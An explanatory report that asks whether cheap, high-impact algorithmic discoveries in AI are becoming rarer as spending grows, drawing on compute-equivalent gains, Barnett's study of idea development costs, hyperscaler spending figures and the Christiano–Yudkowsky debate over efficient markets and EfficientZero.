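# Are cheap, high-impact AI discoveries becoming rarer as spending grows?

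## The question, its terms and the growth in spending

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the training runs in their paper, including side experiments, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations on a single machine with eight graphics chips. At top speed, that machine could do this in five or six days. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

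A cheap, high-impact discovery is an idea that costs very little to find compared with a large training run and greatly increases what a given budget can achieve. The Transformer is a clear example. Yearly spending on AI has risen by hundreds of billions of dollars since 2023, and the question is whether such discoveries have become less frequent over the same period. One reason to expect this is the efficient-market argument that a crowded, well-funded field finds its large, easy gains early. But the answer depends on what "high-impact", "cheap" and "rarer" mean, and under some definitions it follows almost from arithmetic.

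### Measuring what an idea is worth

A developer can improve a model by using more computation, or "compute", to train it. Better methods and better data also help, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. This reduction over time is called algorithmic progress. Barnett cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed falls by a factor of about three each year.

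That figure describes the whole field. For single ideas, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. It compares two models trained with the same compute C, one with the new idea and one without. The gain is C′ divided by C, where C′ is the estimated compute a developer would need to match the first model's score without the idea.

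Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations answers 60 percent of the questions on a test correctly. With a new method and the same budget, it answers 65 percent correctly. If the old method needs 2 × 10²⁴ operations to reach 65 percent, the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. The definition requires every run to make the best possible use of its compute. This matters because a badly tuned baseline makes any new method look good.

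The measured gain also depends heavily on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early method of training a model on human instructions and preferences, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks. They worked from published results, without running their own experiments, and could often give only a lower bound. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that some ideas, including the Transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. A gain measured in a small experiment may therefore overstate or understate the gain at the frontier.

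There is no agreed line between a large gain and a small one, so this report uses working thresholds of its own rather than ones from the literature. A gain of 1.2 or more counts as large, and a gain of 3 or more as very large. The gain must hold across a broad range of tasks; one that holds only in a single domain, such as mathematics, should be described as a gain in that domain. At the historical estimate of a threefold improvement each year, a gain of 3 equals a year of progress from one idea, and a gain of 1.2 equals about two months. Six gains of 1.2 multiply to almost exactly 3, so together they could produce a normal year of progress if they combined perfectly. They may not, since Davidson and colleagues found it unclear how much total improvement the techniques in their survey would give together.

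### Finding an idea, testing it and using it

All the experiments in the Transformer paper, which took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, would now cost between $50 and $225. This estimate uses the assumptions in Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, that a modern AI chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and runs at 15 to 35 percent of its peak speed when training a model.

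That figure excludes salaries, failed attempts, the earlier research the paper built on, and the later, much larger runs that showed how well the design worked at scale, so it understates the full cost of the discovery. However, Barnett notes that researchers with less compute might have reached the same result more frugally, so the cost of the published experiments is not necessarily the minimum.

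From here on, development cost means the compute and labour used to find an idea and first demonstrate it. It excludes the cost of testing the idea at the size of a commercial model, which is often far greater, and the cost of using it. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step, needs no extra training and had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks in the 2023 survey, but it made each answer about ten times as expensive. Another technique has a model write 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model pick the best. Its one-time training took about 0.05 percent of the original training compute, but each answer then cost 200 times as much.

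In their survey, Davidson and colleagues describe such techniques as relatively cheap to develop because fine-tuning (the short extra training a technique may need) typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute. But that figure covers the cost of applying a technique that somebody has already worked out. It excludes failed attempts, and they did not estimate labour costs. The low percentages make cheap discovery plausible but do not establish it.

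The low cost of copying a discovery is also poor evidence that the original was cheap to make. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The team knew that such a system was possible and had some information about how to build it, advantages the original developers lacked.

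Where, then, should the line for "cheap" lie? Two lines are useful, and both are again a matter of choice:

- In fixed dollars, an idea is cheap if its development cost is below $1 million.
- In relative terms, it is cheap if that cost is below 1 percent of the compute cost of a frontier training run of the same year, meaning one of the largest runs that developers were then carrying out.

The relative and fixed tests can give different results. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of around $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which puts the relative line for that year at $500,000. An idea that cost $3 million to find would have failed both tests. For a $500 million training run, the relative line rises to $5 million, so the same idea would pass the relative test but still fail the fixed one. The relative test therefore tends to hide a decline,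 because more expensive ideas qualify as training runs grow. The fixed test can exaggerate a decline. Researchers with large budgets tend to use them, so a drop in discoveries below $1 million may mean only that fewer people now run small experiments.

Many studies count operations instead of dollars, so a rough conversion helps. At the prices that Denain and Wu assume, $1 million buys between 2 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ operations. Barnett implies that frontier models of 2025 took roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations to train, and 1 percent of that is 10²³ to 10²⁴. For 2025, then, the $1 million line and the 1 percent line fall in about the same place. The dollar line also moves, because a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year as it did the year before.

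Salaries are hard to count towards the $1 million limit. Early-career research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter, so three of them would use up the $1 million in under a year, before any spending on compute. Published costs nearly always cover compute alone, so most ideas can only be judged on that basis, and some that look cheap would exceed the limit if salaries were included.

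### What "rarer" can mean

The plainest meaning of "rarer" is a fall in the number of cheap, high-impact finds per year. Another is a fall in the number per dollar or per researcher, which would mean lower returns to effort. A third is a fall in the share of all algorithmic progress that comes from such finds. These measures can move in different directions. In an invented example, each find has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2, and research spending triples from one year to the next.

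| | Year 1 | Year 2, steady progress | Year 2, faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $10 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Cheap finds | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cheap finds per $10 billion | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total algorithmic progress | 3 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Share of progress from cheap finds | 50% | 50% | 34% |

Because gains multiply, the share is a ratio of logarithms. Three gains of 1.2 multiply to 1.73, and log 1.73 is about half of log 3, so the share is about half. In both versions of the second year, the count is unchanged and the yield per dollar has fallen by two thirds. Whether the share has fallen depends entirely on how much progress came from the rest of the spending. The share could rise while the count fell if progress from other sources shrank faster.

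So one person can say that cheap discoveries have become rarer, another can deny it, and both may be right about the same three finds. When budgets multiply within a few years, the yield per dollar will almost inevitably fall unless discoveries multiply too. That fall would not show that good cheap ideas are running out, because the extra money may have gone to something other than looking for them.

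All of these measures count only the ideas that companies disclose, because outsiders can't see the rest. Barnett therefore worked from openly documented models, and he acknowledges that he misses whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind developed and kept secret. If companies have become more secretive since 2023, the number of disclosed discoveries would fall even if the total number hadn't changed.

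### Spending, training compute and staff since 2022

The hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centres, spend the most. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $159 billion for 2022, $154 billion for 2023, $241 billion for 2024, $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026, which is partly a forecast. Totals vary with the choice of companies and the treatment of leases, but the growth is not in dispute. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which includes Oracle and adds new finance leases to cash spending, puts the 2025 total at nearly half a trillion dollars. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies in Fitzgerald's tally spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

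Most of this spending pays for buildings and equipment that also run cloud services and consumer products, rather than for research into better AI. Epoch AI observes that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories. The laboratories' own compute bills are smaller but have grown faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

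These bills cover both research and serving users, but Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing makes it possible to roughly separate the two. Of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts free access at no more than $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use of Claude. The same estimate for the first half of 2025 is $1.20 billion. Spending on these uses therefore grew about fivefold in a year and rose from about half of the compute bill to two thirds. The filing does not disclose how much of it was for staff using Claude in their everyday work.

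Research compute covers much more than the training runs that produce released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute only 9.6 percent of that to final training runs. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they find 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Three companies are a small sample, and the estimates have wide error margins. The percentages are also shares of spending, and experiments probably make up a smaller share of the operations performed because they keep chips less busy than final runs do. Still, OpenAI alone spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on compute for work other than final runs, and new methods come from this work.

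Final training runs have not grown along with that pool. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, while the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Epoch AI judged the dip temporary and expected the next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than during the 2023 surge.

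Growth in research staff is harder to measure than growth in computing power. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, about 170 percent more than a year earlier. Compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of the year rose by 329 percent, so the company added computing power much faster than staff. But the headcount includes all employees, not just researchers, and it is becoming a less useful measure of research effort because Anthropic says Claude made more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September.

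How steep a decline per dollar looks depends on which of these figures is used. If the number of cheap, high-impact finds had stayed level since 2023, the number per dollar of hyperscaler capital spending would have fallen to a fifth of what it was. The number per dollar of Anthropic's compute spending, at its latest annual rate, would have fallen to about a ninetieth. Spending on experiments would be a better measure than either, but no company has published a series for it covering 2022 to 2026.

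## Why spending might exhaust cheap discoveries, and why it might not

The efficient-market argument holds that searching uses up the cheap, large gains, so later searchers find smaller or costlier ones. This goes further than saying that discoveries per dollar fall. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has defended a well-known version of the argument, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has been his chief opponent. Their online debate in late 2021 was about how abruptly powerful AI would arrive, not what ideas cost to find, but much of it concerned whether a crowded field can still contain a large gain that nobody has taken.

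### Christiano's argument

Christiano argues that if a technical goal is obviously worth a lot of money, many people will work on it and try many routes to it. For AI as a whole, this is now hard to dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that he and Yudkowsky discussed a world with hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars invested in AI, which Christiano thought would already look pretty crazy. Current investment is within that range, but his argument is about the people looking for improvements, and most of the money goes elsewhere.

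The next step, which Christiano leaves mostly implicit, is that searchers take the cheapest gains first. In Astral Codex Ten's paraphrase, a company that could make its product ten times better with a trivial change would do so. This step assumes that searchers know roughly which ideas are cheap and good before trying them. Where they can't tell, they try ideas in an order closer to random, and cheap large gains turn up late as well as early.

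Christiano concludes that most progress in heavily funded fields is gradual by most measures, and that nobody has given a good reason to treat AI as an exception. He expected AI with trillions in funding to produce far fewer surprises like AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the earlier trend in computer Go.

For algorithmic problems that people care about, he guessed that big jumps supply about 10 percent of progress on a logarithmic scale and smoother improvement supplies the rest. He also guessed that the jumps' share shrinks as people care more about a problem. If AI methods improve threefold a year, a 10 percent share would amount to one threefold jump per decade or one 1.2-fold jump every 20 months.

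He also didn't expect cheap discoveries to run out soon. In 2021 he estimated that investment in language modelling was three or four orders of magnitude lower than investment in semiconductors. He considered it normal for some people at Google to halve training time by thinking about network designs for a while. He expected such gains to shrink eventually, but not by 2024. Halving training time is a compute-equivalent gain of about 2, which counts as large. A few cheap discoveries of that size since 2023 would therefore be consistent with his view, but a steady stream of them through the late 2020s, when spending is far higher, would count against it.

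Christiano also pointed out that secrecy can make gradual work look like a jump. A private project might put in 20 person-years before announcing anything. At the $350,000 salary assumed earlier for research scientists, that is $7 million in pay alone. An outsider who saw only the published compute could mistake the result for a cheap discovery.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky doubts that the people searching for discoveries know where to look, because investors back methods that have already worked and can't price an insight nobody has had yet. Astral Codex Ten lists Bitcoin among his examples, since no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions appeared a year earlier. He also argues that the Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly at all, rather than enlarging one that had failed.

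He also imagined an investor whose business is making cheetahs faster. The investor would pay for better muscles and tendons but see no reason to study humans, who run slowly. Humans later built machines faster than any animal, but the investor would have kept funding the proven method until very late.

In AI research, this means that the number of researchers can overstate how much searching is going on. Yudkowsky supposed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide worked on machine translation, and that most of them either applied existing techniques to another language or made a tiny change that beat the previous record by about 1 percent. Almost nobody in a field like that is looking for a different approach. If the additional money since 2023 mostly pays for refinements of one method, more people are working on that method while about as few as before are exploring the alternatives.

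The problem with this reply is that it rules out very little. Both men could keep producing examples, one of sudden successes like Bitcoin and the other of technologies that improved gradually, like chess engines and ships. Christiano objected that his own view gives isolated surprises a chance of perhaps one in ten, so a single surprise is only weak evidence against it. An opponent would need to show that such surprises happen more often than that, and to count the many occasions when someone tried and made only modest progress.

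### The dispute over EfficientZero

They came closest to a real test with EfficientZero, a program that learns to play Atari video games from very little practice. *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (2023) describes the benchmark as 26 games with 100,000 interactions allowed in each. That is about two hours of play, or 400,000 video frames, compared with the usual 200 million.

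EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns an internal model of a game and uses it to look ahead through possible moves. MuZero trained this model only on rewards, the estimated value of positions and the choice of moves, which amount to a few numbers at each step. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes EfficientZero's better use of data to auxiliary losses, which are extra error signals used in training. One compares the program's prediction of its next internal state with the state it computes from the actual next screen. That state consists of at least a few hundred numbers, so the program learns much more from each screen.

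*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), the paper that introduced EfficientZero, reports a mean score of 194.3 percent of human performance and a median of 109.0 percent. How large a gain this represents depends on the comparison:

- The program came close to the scores of DQN, a much older DeepMind system, with 500 times less data.
- Its mean and median scores were 176 and 163 percent better than the previous best on the benchmark, or about 2.8 and 2.6 times as high.
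- Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that the most data-efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to match it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that the last kind of comparison was the right one. It is like a compute-equivalent gain, but with hours of play in place of training compute. The figure of 500 measures improvement over an old method, so it includes years of other people's progress.

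Yudkowsky thought the result, if it was as large as it seemed, was a straightforward counterexample, because it came from a line of research that he considered close to the path to general AI and in which DeepMind had invested heavily. Christiano thought the true gain was probably more than fourfold, but doubted that anyone had been trying hard. MuZero did not hold the record on this benchmark even when its paper came out. The record belonged to SPR, a method from a much smaller academic group, which predicted the game's internal states in more detail than MuZero but did not search ahead as MuZero did. Christiano argued that simply combining the two methods would have beaten the record by a good margin, and that academics had not done so mainly because MuZero's search was laborious to rebuild.

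He also guessed that earlier improvement on the benchmark was perhaps fourfold one year and twofold the next. Including EfficientZero's fourfold gain, the total improvement is 32-fold over three years, or a little over threefold a year. A fourfold year is then only slightly above average. All three figures are guesses, though, so the average is also a guess.

Christiano would have been more troubled by evidence that DeepMind had made a serious effort on the same problem in 2020 and failed. In that case he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20 percent chance of large progress. Nobody in the discussion knew how hard DeepMind had tried. Richard Ngo, another participant, argued that if DeepMind believed learning from little data mattered for general AI, its neglect of the problem counted against the idea that people work on what is valuable. Christiano replied that learning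 Atari games in two hours was not a very interesting goal, and that there was perhaps an even chance that DeepMind thought so too.

Christiano accepted that progress can still jump in neglected areas of research. Yudkowsky answered that this might be enough for his argument, because powerful AI could emerge from an area that few people had worked on since a prototype two years earlier. Christiano agreed that his own view depends on the important advances coming from mainstream research, where investment is thousands of times greater than it was in learning Atari games from two hours of practice.

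EfficientZero would not qualify as a cheap, high-impact discovery under the definitions used so far. It reduced the need for data rather than compute, and only in one domain, and Christiano suspected that methods of this kind use more compute. It illustrates how a large, obvious gain can be missed in an area few people study, but it offers almost no evidence about the more crowded areas of AI research.

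### Where a field begins and ends

Whether a field counts as crowded depends on how broadly it is defined. Before the Wright brothers, many people had worked on flight, if balloons and airships count, but few had worked on heavier-than-air machines. Critics of Christiano saw a loophole in this. If a small group transformed AI with a new method, a defender of his view could always reply that few people had been working on that method, even though AI as a whole was crowded. The same reply could explain away every startup that beat a large company.

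Christiano answers by considering shares of total progress. He said that approaches do sometimes come from nowhere and overtake everything else at a task people care about, but that they account for a very small part of total technological progress however one measures it. This avoids the boundary problem as long as the total covers something broad, such as all algorithmic progress in language models, because the jumps in many small subfields average out. The narrower the field, the more its record jumps.

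Averaging works less well when gains differ enormously in size. On a logarithmic scale, one tenfold gain equals about 231 gains of 1 percent. If 199 out of 200 ideas bring gains of 1 percent each and the last brings a tenfold gain, that one idea supplies more than half of all progress. We therefore need evidence from AI research itself to tell whether surprises supply only a small share of progress, because we can't infer it from growth in spending.

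Cause and effect may also run the other way. A field with many small, profitable improvements available will attract many workers, because an ordinary researcher can contribute to it. Crowding and smooth progress would then occur together even if crowding did not make progress smoother. In that case, spending more on a field with only a few large ideas left would leave its progress as uneven as before.

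One participant proposed judging startups by the returns of all of them, including the failures. If startups as a group earned 100 percent a year while the rest of the economy earned 5 percent, investors would clearly be missing something, but a 10 percent return would be an ordinary reward for risk. Cheap discoveries should be judged the same way. Suppose 1,000 teams each spend $100,000 on an unusual idea, and one of them finds a gain of 2. The winner spent $100,000, but the field spent $100 million. A list of cheap successes is therefore compatible with an efficient market in which nobody could have reliably made the discovery for $100,000.

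### Research effort and difficulty

Economists study the same question using totals instead of individual ideas. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats economic growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers at the time of the study as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of about 6 or 7 percent a year over four or five decades. The paper reports declines across the industries, products and firms it covers.

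A simple equation, associated with the economist Charles Jones, relates this decline to the level that a technology has reached:

proportional progress = R × A⁻ᵝ

R is research effort and A is the efficiency of current methods, for example how much performance a unit of training compute yields. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder as methods improve. Each time A doubles, the effort needed for the same percentage improvement is multiplied by 2 to the power β. The effort therefore stays the same if β is 0 and doubles if β is 1. A negative β would mean each improvement made the next one easier.

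Now suppose that research effort doubles every year, while efficiency rises three times a year throughout.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Efficiency, start to end of year | 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 | 9 to 27 |
| Yearly progress | 3 times | 3 times | 3 times |
| Productivity per unit of effort, relative to year 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Yearly progress stays the same, but each unit of effort achieves half as much as it did a year earlier. For the equation to hold, tripling A must cancel a doubling of R, so 3 to the power β equals 2 and β is about 0.63. The result depends on what counts as effort. If effort grew fivefold a year, as Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use recently did, the same threefold progress would imply a β of about 1.5. Estimating β from real data is a separate problem.

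This simple form also attributes all the lost productivity to ideas becoming harder to find. But when effort doubles within a year, some new researchers will run the same experiments as their colleagues, and others will still be learning the job. Productivity would then fall even if the supply of ideas had not changed. Fuller versions of the equation allow for duplicated work by raising R to a power below 1.

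Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the paper by Bloom and colleagues, questions whether constant percentage growth is the right benchmark for judging if research is getting harder. In the example above, efficiency rises by 2 units in the first year, 6 in the second and 18 in the third. The gain per unit of effort is therefore 2, then 3, then 4.5, so by this measure research is getting easier. Proportions suit the present question better, because a compute-equivalent gain is itself a ratio. But the objection shows that whether research productivity is declining depends partly on how it is defined.

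More important for cheap discoveries, the equation doesn't represent individual ideas. Suppose six finds, each with a gain of 1.2, together produce the first year's threefold progress, and effort doubles in the second year. Researchers might make six more finds of the same size, each requiring twice the effort. They might instead make twelve finds that each require the same effort as before but have a gain of only 1.095. Or they might make six finds of the same size with the same effort as before and waste the other half of their effort. Productivity halves in all three cases, but the effort required per find rises only in the first. In the second, the number of large gains drops from six to none, and in the third, cheap discoveries are unchanged.

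Growing budgets could also raise the average cost of a discovery even if cheap discoveries are not running out. A 1.2-fold gain cuts the compute needed for a given result by about 17 percent, which saves about $8 million on a $50 million training run and $83 million on a $500 million run. A company with the larger budget can sensibly pay for searches that would cost the smaller one more than they saved. The expensive discoveries from those searches raise the average, while cheap discoveries continue as before.

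### What could refill the supply

Cheap discoveries might run out because each can be made only once. Knowledge also accumulates, so newcomers must learn more before they can contribute, and teams grow because no member knows everything. AI papers have come to list more authors and references, which fits this account, although changed publishing habits could have the same effect. However, new cheap ideas can also appear in several ways.

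Larger models let researchers test new ideas. Chain-of-thought prompting costs almost nothing to try, but a user could not have discovered it with a model too weak to write a coherent series of steps. In a comment reproduced on Astral Codex Ten, Gwern points out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had useful abilities that nobody could have predicted from the smooth trend in its test scores. Researchers can exploit such unexpected abilities, often without further training. Heavy spending on models may therefore make cheap discoveries possible for people who did not pay for the models.

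This source of ideas depends on models continuing to grow, and final training runs have not grown as fast as research budgets. It also depends on who has access, since anyone with a paid account can try a prompting trick, but trying a change to the training method requires training a model, and only a few companies can train the largest ones.

One idea can also open the way to others. Gwern describes progress as "stacked sigmoids", or stacked S-shaped curves. A new method improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as its easy refinements run out, and the overall trend continues only if another method has begun to rise by then. New methods can come from combining existing ones, as EfficientZero did with two. Ten methods allow 45 pairs and twenty allow 190, so the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of methods, though most pairs will be useless. On this account,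 the overall trend can be smooth even if the easy refinements to each method are severely depleted. A smooth past trend therefore gives little warning that the next method will arrive too late to sustain it.

Finally, better tools make discoveries cheaper to find. Compute gets cheaper each year, researchers share code, and AI systems now write much of it. Experiments that were once too expensive may become routine. But everyone gets the tools at about the same time. They lower the cost of the next discovery but also make it happen sooner, so their lasting effect on the supply of cheap discoveries is unclear.

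In the Jones equation, β is the net effect of depletion and renewal, and it is positive when depletion outpaces renewal. One weakness is that the equation ties difficulty to A, the quality of methods. If new ideas come mainly from larger models, the supply of ideas depends on compute instead, and a β estimated while models were growing quickly would be unreliable for a period of slower growth.

An Astral Codex Ten essay from early 2022 mentions research on science in general that found a constant rate of discovery despite exponential growth in the number of researchers, a pattern that strong depletion of cheap discoveries would produce. The essay concluded that other factors seemed to outweigh depletion in AI at the time, but most of the increase in spending came later.

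### Why companies might leave gains untaken

Even if the supply of cheap discoveries lasts, the efficient-market argument holds only if companies pursue them. They may not, partly because ideas leak. Suppose five companies each train a $500 million model. A 1.2-fold efficiency gain saves each of them $83 million, or about $417 million in all. If rivals copy the idea at once, the company that found it keeps only its own $83 million in savings and gains no advantage over them.

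That is still enough to justify a $1 million search with a good chance of success, so leaks cannot explain why companies would ignore an obvious cheap gain. But leaks can deter companies from trying long shots. With a 1 in 200 chance of success, the search is worth about $400,000 to one company and about $2.1 million to all five together, so each company acting alone would turn it down. A company can recover part of the reward by keeping its discovery secret, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from combining the idea with their own and may lead several companies to pay for the same discovery.

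Cheap discoveries may also remain because companies with the money to make them are paying attention to other things. Beth Barnes, who took part in the 2021 discussion, thought EfficientZero's main addition to MuZero was obvious and was puzzled that DeepMind had not tried it; people had been talking about it since about 2018. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but stressed that he was speculating, suggested that the change might have hurt performance at board games and that the company wanted one algorithm for everything. A company that sensibly prefers a general method can thus leave outsiders to find a large gain on a particular problem. Large AI companies now have similar reasons to prefer changes that fit their existing models, data and software. A researcher with good reasons to believe in a different approach may have no quick way to convince the people who allocate computers.

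Small experiments can also mislead the people who choose what to scale up. An idea might have a gain of 0.9 in a small model, which means it does slight harm, but a gain of 1.5 at the frontier. A team with a small budget would discard it. Another idea might have a gain of 1.5 in the small model and use up an expensive test, only to show no gain at the frontier. If a large test costs millions of dollars, a company will run only a few, and ideas that cost very little to invent will wait in a queue that higher spending has lengthened. An outsider who counted adopted ideas could mistake this backlog for a shortage of ideas.

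New methods usually start out worse than mature ones. Christiano accepts this, but expects that in large fields people will notice that the new method is improving faster and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one. Early cars were poor substitutes for horses, but anyone who followed both could have compared their rates of improvement. The argument rests on the assumption that AI companies watch weak but fast-improving alternatives in this way.

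### What each hypothesis predicts

These arguments lead to four hypotheses, and average development cost is not enough to distinguish them all. It rises if cheap gains are running out, but it also rises if larger budgets add expensive searches to the cheap ones. The cheapest large finds of each year are more informative, because even those should become more expensive or smaller if cheap gains are running out. Measuring effort per gain requires a fixed size of gain, such as 1.2, because many tiny improvements would otherwise make research look productive. The predictions assume that companies disclose the same share of their ideas each year.

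| Hypothesis | Development costs | Sizes of gains | Effort per gain of a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap gains are running out | Rise, even for the cheapest large finds | Shrink, with few large gains at low cost | Rises, even in small, low-budget projects |
| New ideas replace those taken | Stay low for many finds | Hold steady, with clusters after new methods or larger models | Stays level, or falls as tools improve |
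| Bigger budgets add costly searches | Rise on average, while the cheapest finds stay cheap | Hold steady among cheap finds | Rises overall, but not in low-budget projects |
| Crowded fields overlook large gains | Stay low for occasional finds outside the main method | Mostly small, with rare very large ones | Rises within the main method and varies widely outside it |

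## What adopted ideas cost to develop

Checking whether even the cheapest useful ideas are becoming more expensive requires knowing what individual ideas cost. In 2025, Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked out the cost of 36 ideas in what he describes as the first empirical study of the subject. He wanted to know whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting researchers' compute.

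Barnett started from two models released in 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the strongest open models at release, and their developers described the training in detail. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Barnett listed the methods used to pretrain the two models, including those inherited from earlier models in the same families. Every idea on the list was therefore good enough for a major developer to adopt or adapt, which a list of much-cited papers could not guarantee.

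### How Barnett calculates an entry

For each idea, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper and added up the results. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips the researchers used.

The Transformer shows how rough such a sum can be. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the base model took 12 hours to train on eight chips. The paper assumes that each chip performed 9.5 trillion operations a second, so the run took 12 × 3,600 × 8 × 9.5 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. A larger model took 3.5 days and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The team trained both sizes for two translation tasks, plus 18 variants of the base model to see which parts mattered. If each variant required computation proportional to its size, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly three times Barnett's 4 × 10¹⁹.

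The gap could come from the assumed chip speed, which is about 90 percent of the top speed Barnett gives for the same hardware. Real training runs usually achieve far less. Assuming about a third of top speed instead lowers the total to roughly Barnett's figure. An error of this size matters little for the overall trend, because the measured entries span a factor of about 200,000, from 2 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10²³ operations.

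*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a faster way to run the Transformer's attention step, which compares every word in a text with every other. The usual method writes the resulting table to the chip's main memory and reads it back. The new method processes the table in blocks that fit into a small, much faster memory, and recalculates some values later instead of storing them. The result is mathematically the same. In one test, this increased the number of operations from 66.6 to 75.2 billion but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

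To demonstrate the method, Dao and colleagues report about 63 days of training GPT-2 models, copies of an early OpenAI language model, on eight A100 chips. They spent about 47 of those days running existing software for comparison. Barnett's entry of 6.22 × 10²⁰ operations matches the other 16 days if the chips ran at 18 percent of their top speed, so the entry probably omits the comparison runs. At the modern prices used earlier, the 63 days would cost $18,000 to $36,000, but Barnett's operation count converts to only $750 to $3,500. Both amounts are tiny for a method this valuable, but operation counts can evidently understate the cost by a factor of ten or more.

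Nine of the 36 ideas needed so few operations that Barnett calls the amount negligible. Most of them are ways of spreading one training run over many chips. Because the mathematics doesn't change, researchers can test them with a few steps of training, without finishing a model, but they need access to a large cluster. One of the nine, a 2021 method called PTD-P, used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023.

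### The trend in development cost

Among the 27 ideas for which it could be measured, the number of operations used in development grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Whether later ideas still count as cheap depends on what their operation counts are compared with.

The compute used to develop an adopted idea grew 2.53 times a year. Compute per dollar improved about 1.3 times a year, so the cost in dollars grew about 1.95 times a year (2.53 / 1.3). The compute used in frontier training runs grew faster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate of 4.1 times a year for notable models. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year instead, the compute used to develop an idea, as a share of such a run, roughly halved every year.

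| Cost of a typical measured idea | Change each year | Change over five years |
|---|---|---|
| In operations | 2.53 times | 104 times |
| In dollars | 1.95 times | 28 times |
| As a share of a frontier run growing 4.1 times a year | 0.62 times | 0.09 times |
| As a share of a frontier run growing 5 times a year | 0.51 times | 0.03 times |

Across the whole confidence interval, the dollar cost rises at least 1.4-fold a year and the share falls at least 18 percent a year. Ideas therefore became more affordable for a company whose budget grew with its training runs, but not for an outsider with a fixed budget, who had to pay the higher dollar cost. But the share will start to rise if frontier runs level off while experiments keep getting larger.

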